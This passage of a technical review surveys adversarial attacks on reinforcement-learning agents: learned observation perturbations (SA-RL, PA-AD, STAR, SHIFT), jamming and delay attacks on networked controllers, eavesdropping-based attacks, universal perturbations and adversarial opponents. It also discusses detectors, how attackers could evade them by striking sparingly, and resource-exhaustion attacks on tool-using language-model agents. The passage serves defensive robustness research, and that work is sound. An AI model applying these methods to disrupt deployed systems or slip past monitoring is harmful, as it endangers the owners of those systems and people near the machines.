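An attacker who cannot solve the Bellman equation exactly can train a second agent to attack the first. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes this method, the SA-RL attack from the previous section. A neural network receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The attacker clips the change to the permitted set, shows the result to the victim, and records the negative of the victim's reward. After a batch of such steps, a standard training algorithm adjusts the network to make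 the most damaging changes more likely.

This attacker does not need the victim's weights or gradients, but it does need to run the victim many times and see the true states and rewards. The paper compares it with earlier attacks on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Each sensor reading could change by at most ε, and the returns are averages over 50 episodes:

| Robot | ε | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
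|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the HalfCheetah and Ant robots nearly stopped moving. Under SA-RL they ran backwards, which is why their returns are negative. An attack that only makes each action worse can stop a robot, but making it run backwards takes a consistent series of false readings.

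The weakness can occur even without a neural network. In a small grid world, the same paper used an agent whose policy was an exact table. The attacker repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap by shifting its perceived position one cell at a time. A policy with a memory of past observations, computed for that particular attacker, avoided almost all of the harm.

Russo and Proutiere had trained attackers in a similar way in 2019. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point for every step, up to 200. The average return was −103.4 without an attack, −134.6 under a gradient attack, and −163.2 under a learned attacker. It fell to −173.6 when the learned attacker also used the victim's gradients to decide which changes to try during training, though the attacker was then no longer black-box.

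For Pong, Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem of huge images by describing each screen with four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle. The attacker could move one object by one pixel. After 500 games of practice, it had driven the victim's score close to the lowest possible. This shortcut works only if someone knows in advance which numbers matter.

### Choosing the action first, then the image

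Sun and colleagues found a more general shortcut. A false observation does harm only through the action it produces, so the attacker can search among actions, which are usually far fewer than observations. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, whereas its screens contain thousands of pixels. In their attack, PA-AD, a "director" learns which direction to push the victim's choice of action in each state, and an "actor" searches the permitted observations for the one that pushes it furthest in that direction.

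If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names a target action a*. The actor then looks for the observation ŝ in B(s) that maximises

π(a* | ŝ) − max over a ≠ a* of π(a | ŝ).

This is the target's margin over its closest rival. After the victim acts, the director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it like any other agent. At state A in the trap example, it would discover by trial and error that the second action leads to −10. It would not have to learn about pixels, because the actor handles them.

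Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD finds an optimal attack if its director and actor both solve their problems exactly. In practice, the director is a trained network and the actor follows gradients, so neither solution is exact. The actor needs the victim's weights, which makes PA-AD a white-box attack.

The gain was largest on images. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps against the DQN agents and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes:

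| Game | ε | No attack | MinBest | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |

SA-RL did almost no damage here, although in theory its best solution is just as harmful as PA-AD's. It has to learn how to change every pixel, and it did not manage that in the available time. The permitted changes were too small for an ordinary screen to show. In Pong, the limit ε was about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

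PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL on three of the four simulated robots, lowering the return to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant. Its advantage was largest on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, while the others have 17 or fewer. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, where it lowered the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

### Two attacks from 2025

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, a white-box attack that uses the gradient to set whether each sensor reading is pushed up or down, and a trained network to set how hard. A robot's balance may depend on a few joint angles, in which case pushing every reading equally hard would waste some of the effort. The network is trained on the negative of the victim's reward, plus a term intended to spread the victim's visits over more states.

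They tested STAR on simulations of two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, which earn reward for moving forward without using too much torque. The comparison included random noise and eight gradient attacks. These are the average rewards per step over 20 episodes:

| Robot | ε | No attack | Best gradient attack | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
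| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

STAR cut the reward by 33.9% for Aliengo and 37.4% for ANYmal, while the best gradient attack cut it by 28.4% and 31.5%. The paper reports 45.4% and 38.2% for ANYmal because it divides that robot's losses by Aliengo's undisturbed reward. STAR's lead over the best gradient attack is about two standard errors for Aliengo and four for ANYmal, so the evidence that STAR does more damage is stronger for ANYmal.

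The experiment shows that learning where to push improves on gradient attacks, which earlier work had already made likely. It did not include SA-RL or PA-AD, so it leaves open whether STAR is stronger than other learned attackers. The paper's theorems on when an attack succeeds don't settle this either, because their central quantity is the sum of the changes in probability over all of the victim's actions, which is always zero.

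SHIFT, a second attack from 2025, drops the usual limit on the size of a change and produces a clean picture of a different scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present it in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that changes limited by a norm rarely alter what an image shows. Even a visibly noisy picture of a crosswalk still has the pedestrians in it, and a defence that removes noise can recover them.

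SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The attacker trains it on ordinary play to produce a plausible next frame from the last few frames and actions. During an attack, each denoising step also uses a gradient to move the image towards one that would make the victim choose an action with a low Q value in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise normal frames, corrects the image when it starts to look unnatural.

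SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds on the true recent frames and makes a local change, such as removing a pedestrian. SHIFT-I builds on the frames that the victim has already seen, most of them false, and so creates an imaginary sequence of events. For example, a driving agent might see frames in which it has already passed the crosswalk when it is still approaching it.

The main comparison used Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and a defence called DP-DQN that cleans up images with its own diffusion model. An undefended agent that nobody attacks scores about 34. The defended agent's average scores over 10 runs were:

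| Attack on the defended agent | Score |
|---|---|
| PA-AD with ε = 15/255 | 29.0 |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 |

These figures compare attacks that choose from different perturbation sets, so they do not show that SHIFT is a better search method than PA-AD. Like MinQ, SHIFT is short-sighted, because the Q values that guide it are calculated as if no further attack will follow. Its strength comes from the larger set of images available to it, which suggests that the defence had held up against faint noise partly because such noise could not hide a car.

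Sun, Liu and colleagues also report that SHIFT's images look more realistic than those of other attacks. But one of their measures is the error of the network that corrects the images during the attack, so SHIFT was bound to do well on it. On two measures of similarity to the true frame, SHIFT-O did better than every other attack in the comparison, while SHIFT-I did worse than the faintest pixel attacks.

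### Why a found attack gives only an upper bound

Since the worst-case return is a minimum over all permitted rules, any particular attack ν′ leaves the victim with at least that much:

worst-case return ≤ J(π, ν′).

The same holds for any disturbance that stays within the permitted set, including noise. A test that lowers an agent's return to 2,500 therefore proves that the worst-case return is 2,500 or less, and a better attack may lower the return much further.

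This happened with an Ant robot trained with SA-PPO, a method that penalises a policy for changing its actions when its inputs change slightly. Its return was 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under Robust Sarsa and 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest attack known when its paper appeared. Judged by SA-RL, the defence preserved more than half of the return. When Sun and colleagues used PA-AD with the same ε, the return fell to −1,296.

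PA-AD does not always give the lowest return either. Sun and colleagues trained a Hopper robot to withstand PA-AD, and it earned 2,521 under that attack but 1,529 under SA-RL. The two numbers would be equal if both attackers had found their optimal solutions, so PA-AD's result must be at least about 1,000 above the worst case. SA-RL may also have missed the worst case, because an attacker's training can stop too early or settle on a mediocre solution, and its results depend on settings such as the learning rate. For this reason, the SA-RL paper tested each agent against hundreds of separately configured attackers and reported the lowest return.

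The full-strength SHIFT-I attack was also not optimal, even within its own set of images. The defended Freeway agent scored 10.6 when the attacker steered the images towards bad actions at every step, but 7.4 when the attacker steered them at only a quarter of the steps and showed unsteered imaginary frames at the rest. An attacker free to steer at every step could have used this more restrained attack instead.

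If a tester has run several attacks, the lowest return gives the tightest upper bound on the agent's worst-case return. Sun and colleagues also report an average across attacks, which can mislead. For the SA-PPO Ant robot, the average is as high as 2,855 because it includes random noise and other weak attacks that barely lower the agent's return. The lowest return for Ant, −1,296, is itself an estimate from 50 episodes, with a standard error of about 130.

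To be sure that an agent will not do worse than some figure, its owner needs a lower bound, and that requires a proof about every permitted attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that the largest loss of value is at most

2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. D is the total variation distance, the most that any permitted false observation can change the probability of any set of actions. Russo and Proutiere prove a similar bound. Both imply that a policy is safer if it responds smoothly to its inputs.

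For most agents, though, the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of D is about 19,800. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could lower the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01, so that no permitted false observation shifts the action probabilities by more than one percentage point. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, D is 1 whenever a permitted change alters its action in even one state.

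## Blocked and delayed signals

Most attacks described so far need a well-chosen false signal, but jamming only has to stop messages from arriving, which can also happen by accident. *Quantized State Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2021) notes that heavy legitimate traffic can block a channel just as an attacker can, and uses one model for both. Control engineers studied this kind of denial of service, in which the channel is blocked, well before reinforcement-learning researchers did. Their results show that the timing of lost messages can matter far more than the number.

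In the usual setup, sensors send the state of a machine to a controller, which sends back a command. If either message is lost, the machine needs a fallback command. Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa (2016), in *Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses*, set the command to zero. Other researchers repeat the last command that arrived.

### How much loss a controller can survive

Suppose a robot's tilt grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step when the command goes missing, and halves when the command arrives. If the channel loses a share ρ of the commands, the tilt shrinks in the long run when

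ρ ln 1.2 + (1 − ρ) ln 0.5 < 0,

which means ρ below about 0.79. The robot can therefore lose up to 79% of its commands and still settle. Cetinkaya and colleagues prove a general version of this condition for linear systems. It assumes a limit on the long-run share of failed messages, but not that the failures are random or independent, so it covers accidents, attacks and mixtures of the two.

Engineers often ask for more than this. Mean-square stability requires the average of the squared tilt, taken over many possible runs, to shrink as well. If each command goes missing independently with probability p, the condition is

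1.44p + 0.25(1 − p) < 1,

or p below about 0.63. At 70% loss, the tilt in a typical run shrinks by about 8% per step, while the average squared tilt grows by about 8% per step. The average grows because in a few unlucky runs hardly any commands arrive, and the tilt in those runs becomes enormous.

In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, found a similar threshold for estimating a state instead of controlling it. A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They assumed that each measurement arrives independently with probability λ. For a single quantity that grows by a factor α > 1 per step, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

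λ > 1 − 1/α².

With α = 1.2, the filter can lose up to 69% of its measurements. The limit for control is lower, at 63%, because an arriving command only halves the tilt, while an arriving measurement removes most of the accumulated error. In their example, with α = 1.25, the threshold was an arrival rate of 36%, and the error changed sharply between simulations at 30% and 40%. For systems with several interacting variables, the formula gives only a minimum arrival rate, and the filter may need a higher one.

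### Jamming with limits on frequency and duration

An attacker has no reason to drop messages independently. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore assume nothing about the jammer's strategy and limit only how often and how long it jams. In any period of length L, they allow

- at most η + L/τ_D separate jams, and
- at most κ + L/T of total jammed time.

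Over long periods, jams start at most once every τ_D on average and take up at most 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ let the jammer exceed these limits for a while.

During a jam, the machine keeps acting on the last command it received. De Persis and Tesi measure its distance from the desired state with a Lyapunov function, a single number that works like the energy of a swing and is zero only at rest. This number falls at a rate of at least ω₁ when communication works and rises at a rate of at most ω₂ when it doesn't. They prove that the system is stable if

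Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂).

Δ* is the longest gap between attempts to communicate during a jam. It appears because the controller may not detect that a jam has ended until its next attempt, so each jam can interrupt communication for up to Δ* longer than the jam itself. Stability here means that the effect of the starting position dies away and that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations. The 79% in the tilt example has the same form as the right-hand side, with ln 2 as the rate of decay and ln 1.2 as the rate of growth.

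The guarantee can be very cautious. For one unstable system with two variables, it covered jamming for about 3% of the time with a standard controller and about 10% with another. In a simulation with the second controller, the system stayed under control while jams took up about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi attribute the gap to rough bounds on the growth during a jam and to the range of jamming patterns the theorem covers. However, they generated the simulated jams at random, so the result does not show that the system would survive the same amount of jamming from an attacker who chose the timing.

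Random loss and jamming can also occur together. Suppose the channel in the tilt example loses 60% of the commands by itself, and a jammer can block 25% of all attempts. If the jammer cannot tell which commands would fail anyway, it will block some of those too, so the total loss is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%, and the tilt still shrinks. If it blocks only commands that would otherwise arrive, the total loss rises to 85% and the tilt grows. Cetinkaya and colleagues analyse both cases. They also point out that a jammer that transmits only when there is a message to block may be harder to detect, because the losses can look like ordinary network trouble.

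### Thirteen losses in a row

A machine that is stable in the long run can still exceed a safety limit along the way. Suppose the robot's tilt is now 1, and it falls over if the tilt passes 10. After 13 missing commands in a row, the tilt is 1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7, so the robot falls.

An attacker who can block 10% of the commands over 130 steps can block the first 13, even though this rate is far below any of the thresholds above. If the channel instead loses each command independently with probability 10%, the probability that it loses those 13 is 10⁻¹³, and the probability that it loses any 13 in a row during the 130 steps is only about one in 94 billion. If the attacker spread the 13 losses evenly, one in every ten steps, the tilt would shrink by a factor of more than 400 over each ten steps.

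The attacker also has to start at the right moment. After ten successful commands, the tilt would be about 0.001, and 13 losses would raise it only to about 0.01. On a real robot, gusts and bumps keep pushing the tilt back up, which gives the attacker new opportunities. De Persis and Tesi describe a similar effect in an example system that, without outside disturbances, can survive jams that grow longer without limit, because it is closer to rest when each jam begins. No schedule of communication can protect an unstable system from jams of unlimited length if there are disturbances.

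Their theorem allows any value of κ, the constant that permits temporary excesses, so a system can remain stable despite a long jam. But their bound on the deviation grows exponentially with κ. An engineer who checks only the stability condition could approve a system that would in theory recover from a jam, but could first deviate far enough to collide with a wall.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, turn the calculation round and ask how many steps a jammer must block to cause a crash. If V₀ is the starting value of the Lyapunov function, V_crit is its value at the safety limit, and G is the most that a deviation can grow in one jammed step, the number N must satisfy

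N ≥ ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G).

For the robot, V is the squared tilt, so V₀ = 1, V_crit = 100 and G = 1.2. The formula gives 12.6, which rounds up to 13 jammed steps. A command that gets through between two jams can only reduce V, so breaking up the run of jams never lowers the number required. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the robot, which becomes less accurate as the tilt grows.

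Accidental losses also come in runs, for example when a truck parks in front of an antenna. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) studies the estimation problem of Sinopoli and colleagues on a channel where the chance of losing a message depends on whether the previous one was lost. Suppose the robot's channel still loses 10% of commands on average, but after each loss the next command is lost with probability 0.9. The probability of losing a given 13 commands in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.028, or about one in 35. Mean-square stability also fails, because the average squared tilt grows within a burst by a factor of at least 0.9 × 1.44 ≈ 1.3 per step. This happens even though the 10% loss rate is far below the 63% limit for independent losses.

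A test that drops signals independently, even at the right average rate, can miss the danger from ordinary bursts of losses. A test with a jammer would reveal that danger, but not how often such bursts occur.

### Late messages

Sinopoli and colleagues observe that a message that arrives too late to use is equivalent to a lost one. A late message that the controller still uses can do more harm than a lost one. Suppose the controller in the tilt example sends a command equal to −0.7 times its latest reading, which reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5. If every reading is one step old, the tilt swings from side to side but still dies away. If every reading is two steps old, the swings grow by about 6% per step, even though the same controller can tolerate losing three-quarters of its messages.

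The delay may arise while the agent receives its observation, computes an action or sends the action. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that only the total delay affects the agent's decisions, so researchers can treat all three as a delay in observation.

If the delay is constant and known, the agent can account for it by treating the last observed state and the actions it has chosen since then as a single state, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process. This makes the state space much larger. With 18 possible actions and a delay of five steps, there are about 1.9 million sequences of pending actions for each observed state.

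Real delays vary, and an agent often cannot know how long its next action will take to arrive. A common remedy is to hold every action until the longest expected delay has passed. This makes the timing predictable, but the agent always reacts as slowly as it would under the longest delay. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, instead have the agent send a table of actions. Each row is for a different arrival time, and the later entries in a row are for the steps that follow if no newer table arrives. For example, if a table based on the state at step 17 arrives at step 20, the machine uses the third row. If no newer table has arrived by step 22, it uses the third action in that row.

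Wikman and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with randomly generated delays and with delays recorded on a WiFi network. It earned the highest average return in every benchmark except one, where it was within a standard deviation of the best method that assumes a constant delay. The recorded delays were correlated over time, which helps the method because it uses recent delays to guess which of its earlier actions the robot is carrying out. A jammer could choose delays that make those guesses wrong, but the experiments did not test this.

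Delay does less harm when it affects only the feedback an agent learns from, because old feedback is still useful for learning, whereas a steering command loses its value within moments. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) describe a result in which an attacker chooses how many episodes late each batch of feedback arrives. The agent's total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly as √T + √D, where T is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 episodes and feedback from each arriving ten episodes late, √T + √D is about 416, which is small next to 10,000.

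### Jamming a learned controller

The same review remarked that very few researchers had studied jamming of an agent's rewards, observations or actions, even though jamming is among the most common attacks on networked systems. Most work concerned false signals. The review listed open problems, including when a jammer does the most damage and whether jamming alone could make an agent learn a policy chosen by the attacker.

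One earlier experiment bears on the timing. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, disturbed the observations of trained agents either at random moments or at moments chosen to do harm. These are the average scores of agents trained with the DQN method:

| Task | No attack | Random timing | Most damaging chosen timing |
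|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 4.2 |
| Collecting bananas | 12.1 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| Driving a small car | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Disturbances at random times cut the robot arm's score by about a quarter, and disturbances at chosen times cut it by 86%. But these figures are averages over three kinds of disturbance: a Gaussian filter, a gradient attack, and replacing the observation with zeros. Only the last resembles a missing message. The random attack was also limited to 40 disturbances per episode, while the most damaging attack struck whenever a score passed a threshold, so part of the difference may come from the number of disturbances.

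Haroon and colleagues simulated jamming attacks on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that flies in a vertical plane. For each system, they trained jammers against four fixed controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is calculated by a standard formula, and the other three were trained by reinforcement learning. The trained controllers also decide how long to wait before sending the next command, which reduces communication but leaves longer gaps between commands. Their safety layer takes over when it predicts danger, but the jammer can block its commands too because they travel over the same channel.

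At each decision, the jammer observes the machine and either lets the next command through or blocks the channel for a number of short time steps. While the channel is blocked, the motors repeat the last command they received. The jammer's reward rises with the Lyapunov function, includes a bonus for a crash, and falls with the time spent jamming.

The learned jammer crashed all 12 controllers in every episode. Haroon and colleagues compared it with a jammer that blocks the channel at regular intervals and a greedy one that blocks it whenever the Lyapunov function would rise at the next step. Against the LQR controllers, the regular jammer failed to crash the pendulum in 97% of episodes, and the greedy one failed to crash the drone in 42%. The greedy jammer misses some of the most useful jams because they do no harm at the next step.

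The table shows how many time steps, of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds each, a jammer had to block to crash the LQR controllers:

| Machine | Minimum from the formula | One block from the start, to crash 95% of episodes | Learned jammer, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 | 30 | 22.7 |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 30 | 21.9 |
| Drone | 5 | More than 80 | 18.9 |

One of the last two columns is an average, and the other is a number large enough for nearly all starting positions. That difference probably doesn't explain the drone's results, where the gap between the columns is too wide. The learned jammer usually waited one step before it attacked. By then the controller had probably sent a correction, and a drone that keeps repeating a correction will flip over. If so, the jammer exploited the fallback of repeating the last command.

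The drone jammer still caused a crash in every episode when it could observe only the drone's position, and when the noise in its observations was larger than the drone's initial deviation.

These results answer the review's question about timing for three simulated machines. Researchers have therefore begun to study the jamming of learned controllers, but they have done little to compare it with accidental message loss. Haroon and colleagues did not include a random jammer, Wikman and colleagues did not include an attacker, and Yang and colleagues mixed missing observations with false ones. None of the three compared how much a learned policy's performance drops when an attacker removes messages with how much it drops when the same number are lost by chance.

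## What the attacker spends and what the defender loses

Nodari argues that a denial-of-service attack on a reinforcement-learning agent usually requires no highly specialised knowledge or technique, while the agent's owner loses the value it must produce to repay the cost of training and deploying it.

An attack on an agent's sensors leaves the trained policy intact, so the owner doesn't lose the money already spent on training. Suppose a warehouse robot cost £1 million to train and earns £2,000 a day. A day of attack costs the owner £2,000 plus any damage the robot does, and the robot is as useful as before once the attack ends. The comparison between the attacker's spending and the defender's loss therefore depends on what the agent would have earned during the attack and what the attacker must spend to sustain it.

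The demands on an attacker include knowledge of the victim, access to its signals, the number of steps to disturb, computing time and the risk of detection. Reducing one of these often increases another.

### Knowledge from eavesdropping

In the black-box attacks that Huang, Papernot and colleagues studied in 2017, the attacker did not know the victim's weights but could train a substitute on the same task. That is a lot to assume when the task runs in a private factory or a company's own simulator. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) instead studies an attacker that cannot interact with the environment and can only eavesdrop on the signals between the environment and the agent.

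Their example is a car that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the agent runs. The server returns its commands on a separate channel, which may be encrypted. The attacker may therefore be able to read only some of the signals. This gives four levels of access, named after the signals, with S for states (here, the screens of a game), R for rewards and A for actions. At each level, the attacker trains a stand-in model to predict something from the signals available to the attacker, uses the model's gradient to compute a harmful change to the screen, and shows the changed screen to the victim.

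| Level | What the stand-in learns to predict | How well the attack transferred to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| S | The next screen | Usually worst, but close to the benchmark in Breakout |
| SR | The victim's return from the current screen | Generally needed larger changes to match the benchmark |
| SA | The victim's next action | Comparable to the benchmark in all four games |
| SRA | Any of these, plus the next screen after each possible action | Also let the attacker choose when to strike |

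The benchmark was an attacker who could train a substitute in the victim's environment. The victims were agents that played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, trained with two algorithms and hardened beforehand against random noise.

A model that only predicts the next screen can produce attacks on an agent that chooses moves. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this surprising result to features the two networks share. To predict the next screen of Breakout, a network has to track the ball and the paddle, and the agent relies on the same objects. The prediction also contains the agent's policy indirectly, because the paddle's movement reveals the agent's action. In the other games, many objects move independently of the agent, so the prediction model learns much that is unrelated to the policy.

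Refining each change over several gradient steps worked no better than using a single step. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the extra steps fit the change too closely to the stand-in, which makes it less effective against the victim.

Eavesdropping takes time, though. The attacker trained the stand-ins for 2.5 million iterations on batches of 64 steps. These came from a store of 100,000 steps, which the attacker went through 30 times before refilling it. If each iteration used one batch, the attacker needed about 53 refills, or 5.3 million steps of the victim's play. An Atari agent usually acts 15 times a second, so collecting that many steps would take about four days of continuous eavesdropping.

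Nodari's claim about what an attacker needs to know holds up well. An attacker can do serious harm without the agent's weights, its reward function or any idea of its goal. But all four levels assume that the attacker can alter the screens before the agent receives them, which may be much harder than getting a recording of the traffic.

### Fewer steps, better chosen

An attacker who disturbs fewer steps needs access less often. In the strategically timed attack, Lin and colleagues decide when to strike by how strongly the victim prefers its best action to its worst:

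c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker alters the screen only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. Across five Atari games, altering the screen at an average of 25% of steps lowered the score as much as altering it at every step. At 15 decisions a second, the attacker still alters nearly four screens a second.

Some agents, such as those trained with DQN, estimate Q values rather than action probabilities. Lin and colleagues convert these Q values into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each value and divides by the sum of the results. The probabilities therefore depend on the scale of the rewards. Two actions worth 11 and 10 give c = 0.46, but the same actions would give c = 0.05 if all rewards were divided by ten. The attacker therefore has to tune β for each victim.

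The method also needs the victim's preferences, so it attacks at fewer steps but requires more knowledge. Inkawhich and colleagues built a version for an eavesdropper at the SRA level. One model predicts the next screen for every possible action, another estimates the return from each of those screens, and the attacker acts when the estimates differ widely. This version did much better than attacking at random moments, but worse than the original method with a substitute trained in the victim's environment.

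Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, search for the critical moments directly. They train a second policy that decides, in each state, whether to let the victim act or to replace its action with a random one. This policy tries to lower the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. They then compared its choices with the same number of replacements at random moments, in three simulated sports and three driving tasks. The table shows how often the victim failed:

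| Task | No replacements | Random moments | Critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Blocking a runner | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Penalty kicks | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Leaving a motorway | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Cutting in from a slip road | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Random actions at critical moments raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points, while the same number of random actions at randomly chosen moments raised it by 3 to 6 points. The difference comes from timing alone, because the replacement actions were random in both cases.

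Timing helps much less when the attacker cannot control the victim's actions. Jiang and colleagues also used the critical moments to train an opponent that could affect the victim only through its own movements. Rewarding the opponent more for disrupting the victim at those moments increased its success rate by only 3 to 7 points.

### Computing time

Lin and colleagues found each altered screen with an optimisation method that may be too slow for a game running at 60 frames a second. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) did the computation before the attack. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the agent when added to almost any screen.

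To find the pattern, the attacker watches one episode, copies the victim's network, and keeps the screens where the choice of action matters most. The attacker then goes through these screens, starting with a blank pattern. Whenever the pattern fails to change the victim's action, the attacker adds the smallest change that does, and trims the result so that no pixel changes by more than ε. The search ends when the pattern changes the victim's action on 95% of the screens.

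This preparation took 36 seconds on average for a DQN agent playing Pong. A stricter version, which adds the same pattern to each of the four screens the agent sees at once, took 138 seconds. Adding the pattern during the game took 0.027 milliseconds, well within the limit of about 16 milliseconds before the next frame. Patterns that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, or two and a half brightness levels in an ordinary image, destroyed the performance of nearly every agent in three Atari games.

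The fast gradient sign method was also quick enough, at 1.3 milliseconds per step, and it did more damage. But it computes a change to all four screens at once, when three of them are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker has to rewrite that memory. With the universal patterns of Tekgul and colleagues, the attacker only has to add a pattern to each new screen as it arrives. This requires less access and less time, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the victim's network. Tekgul and colleagues left a version for attackers without that knowledge to future work.

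Schott and colleagues estimate that preparing the attack takes tens to thousands of passes through the network, and that running it takes no further computation. They explain that the attack is weaker because the attacker no longer fits the change to each observation. The attacker saves more computation as the number of victims grows, because one pattern should work on every machine that runs the same policy.

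Robots with a continuous range of actions were harder to mislead. On simulated walking robots, the attack took 9 to 36 seconds to prepare, but it needed changes of 0.2 or more to be effective. Tekgul and colleagues suggest this is because their attack lowers the network's estimate of how good the situation is, and a robot may still choose the right movement when that estimate is too low.

So an attacker who has the weights needs little computation, much less than one who has to learn by practice. The neutral agents of Peng and colleagues, which learned by practice, trained for about two million episodes on one map.

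### Attacking as an opponent

An attacker who cannot tamper with the victim's signals can sometimes enter the same environment as another player. The victim's observations are then genuine, and the attacker does harm through what its own body or vehicle does in front of the victim. Researchers call the attacker's rule for choosing these actions an adversarial policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced an early method in 2020 that rewards the attacker for winning. When Jiang and colleagues ran it on their six tasks, the attacker succeeded in 37% of sumo matches, 51% of attempts to block a runner, 68% of penalty kicks, and 27% to 33% of attempts in the driving tasks. These numbers are hard to interpret without the success rate of an ordinary opponent. Two equally good wrestlers would each win about half of the matches that produce a winner, so the 37% in sumo is not evidence of a hidden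 weakness.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with rewards designed for each victim. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to write four candidate reward functions, trained an attacker briefly with each, and gave the results of the best one back to the model for the next round. After four rounds and 32 calls to the model, the resulting functions rewarded the sumo attacker for staying upright and unbalancing its opponent, among other things. Together with the training on critical moments, these rewards raised the success rates to 65% in sumo, 85% against the runner, 91% in penalty kicks and 54% to 60% in driving.

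The attacker in these experiments needs no access to the victim's software, but it observes everything the victim observes. That is reasonable in a simulated sport, but on a real road one driver cannot normally see another car's camera images. The attacker also trains against a victim whose policy never changes, and an owner who retrains the victim regularly could force the attacker to start again.

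### The risk of detection

A detector can look for signs of an attack in the agent's behaviour instead of its inputs. Tekgul and colleagues built one that relies on regular patterns in the order of an agent's actions. Before deployment, it records how often each action follows another during safe play. After deployment, it measures how far the current episode departs from that record and raises an alarm if the difference stays too large for a certain time.

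The detector caught all five attacks that Tekgul and colleagues tried in Pong, with no false alarms. It was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent in Freeway, but less effective in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had seen enough actions. It was designed to catch attackers who disturb the whole episode. Tekgul and colleagues concede that an attacker could escape it by striking less often, but argue that this would also reduce the damage. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction might be small if the attacker chooses the moments well.

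An older defence, Visual Foresight, predicts each new screen from the previous ones and acts on the prediction when the real screen seems wrong. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it restored the full score under the fast gradient sign method. With the same ε, the score was only 0.7 under one universal pattern and −21 under another. So a detector that works against one attack may not work against others.

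Even perfect detection doesn't necessarily restore the service. Tekgul and colleagues propose suspending the game when the alarm sounds. With this rule, the agent neither lost nor won its attacked Pong games, so an attacker who only wants to stop the agent still succeeds. The detector may even make the attack easier if the attacker can trigger the alarm with crude changes.

### Attacks that run up the bill

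An exhaustion attack denies service by making the agent use too much time or energy on its decisions. Most recent evidence comes from language-model agents that call external programs, known as tools. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, but the experiments measure time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of return.

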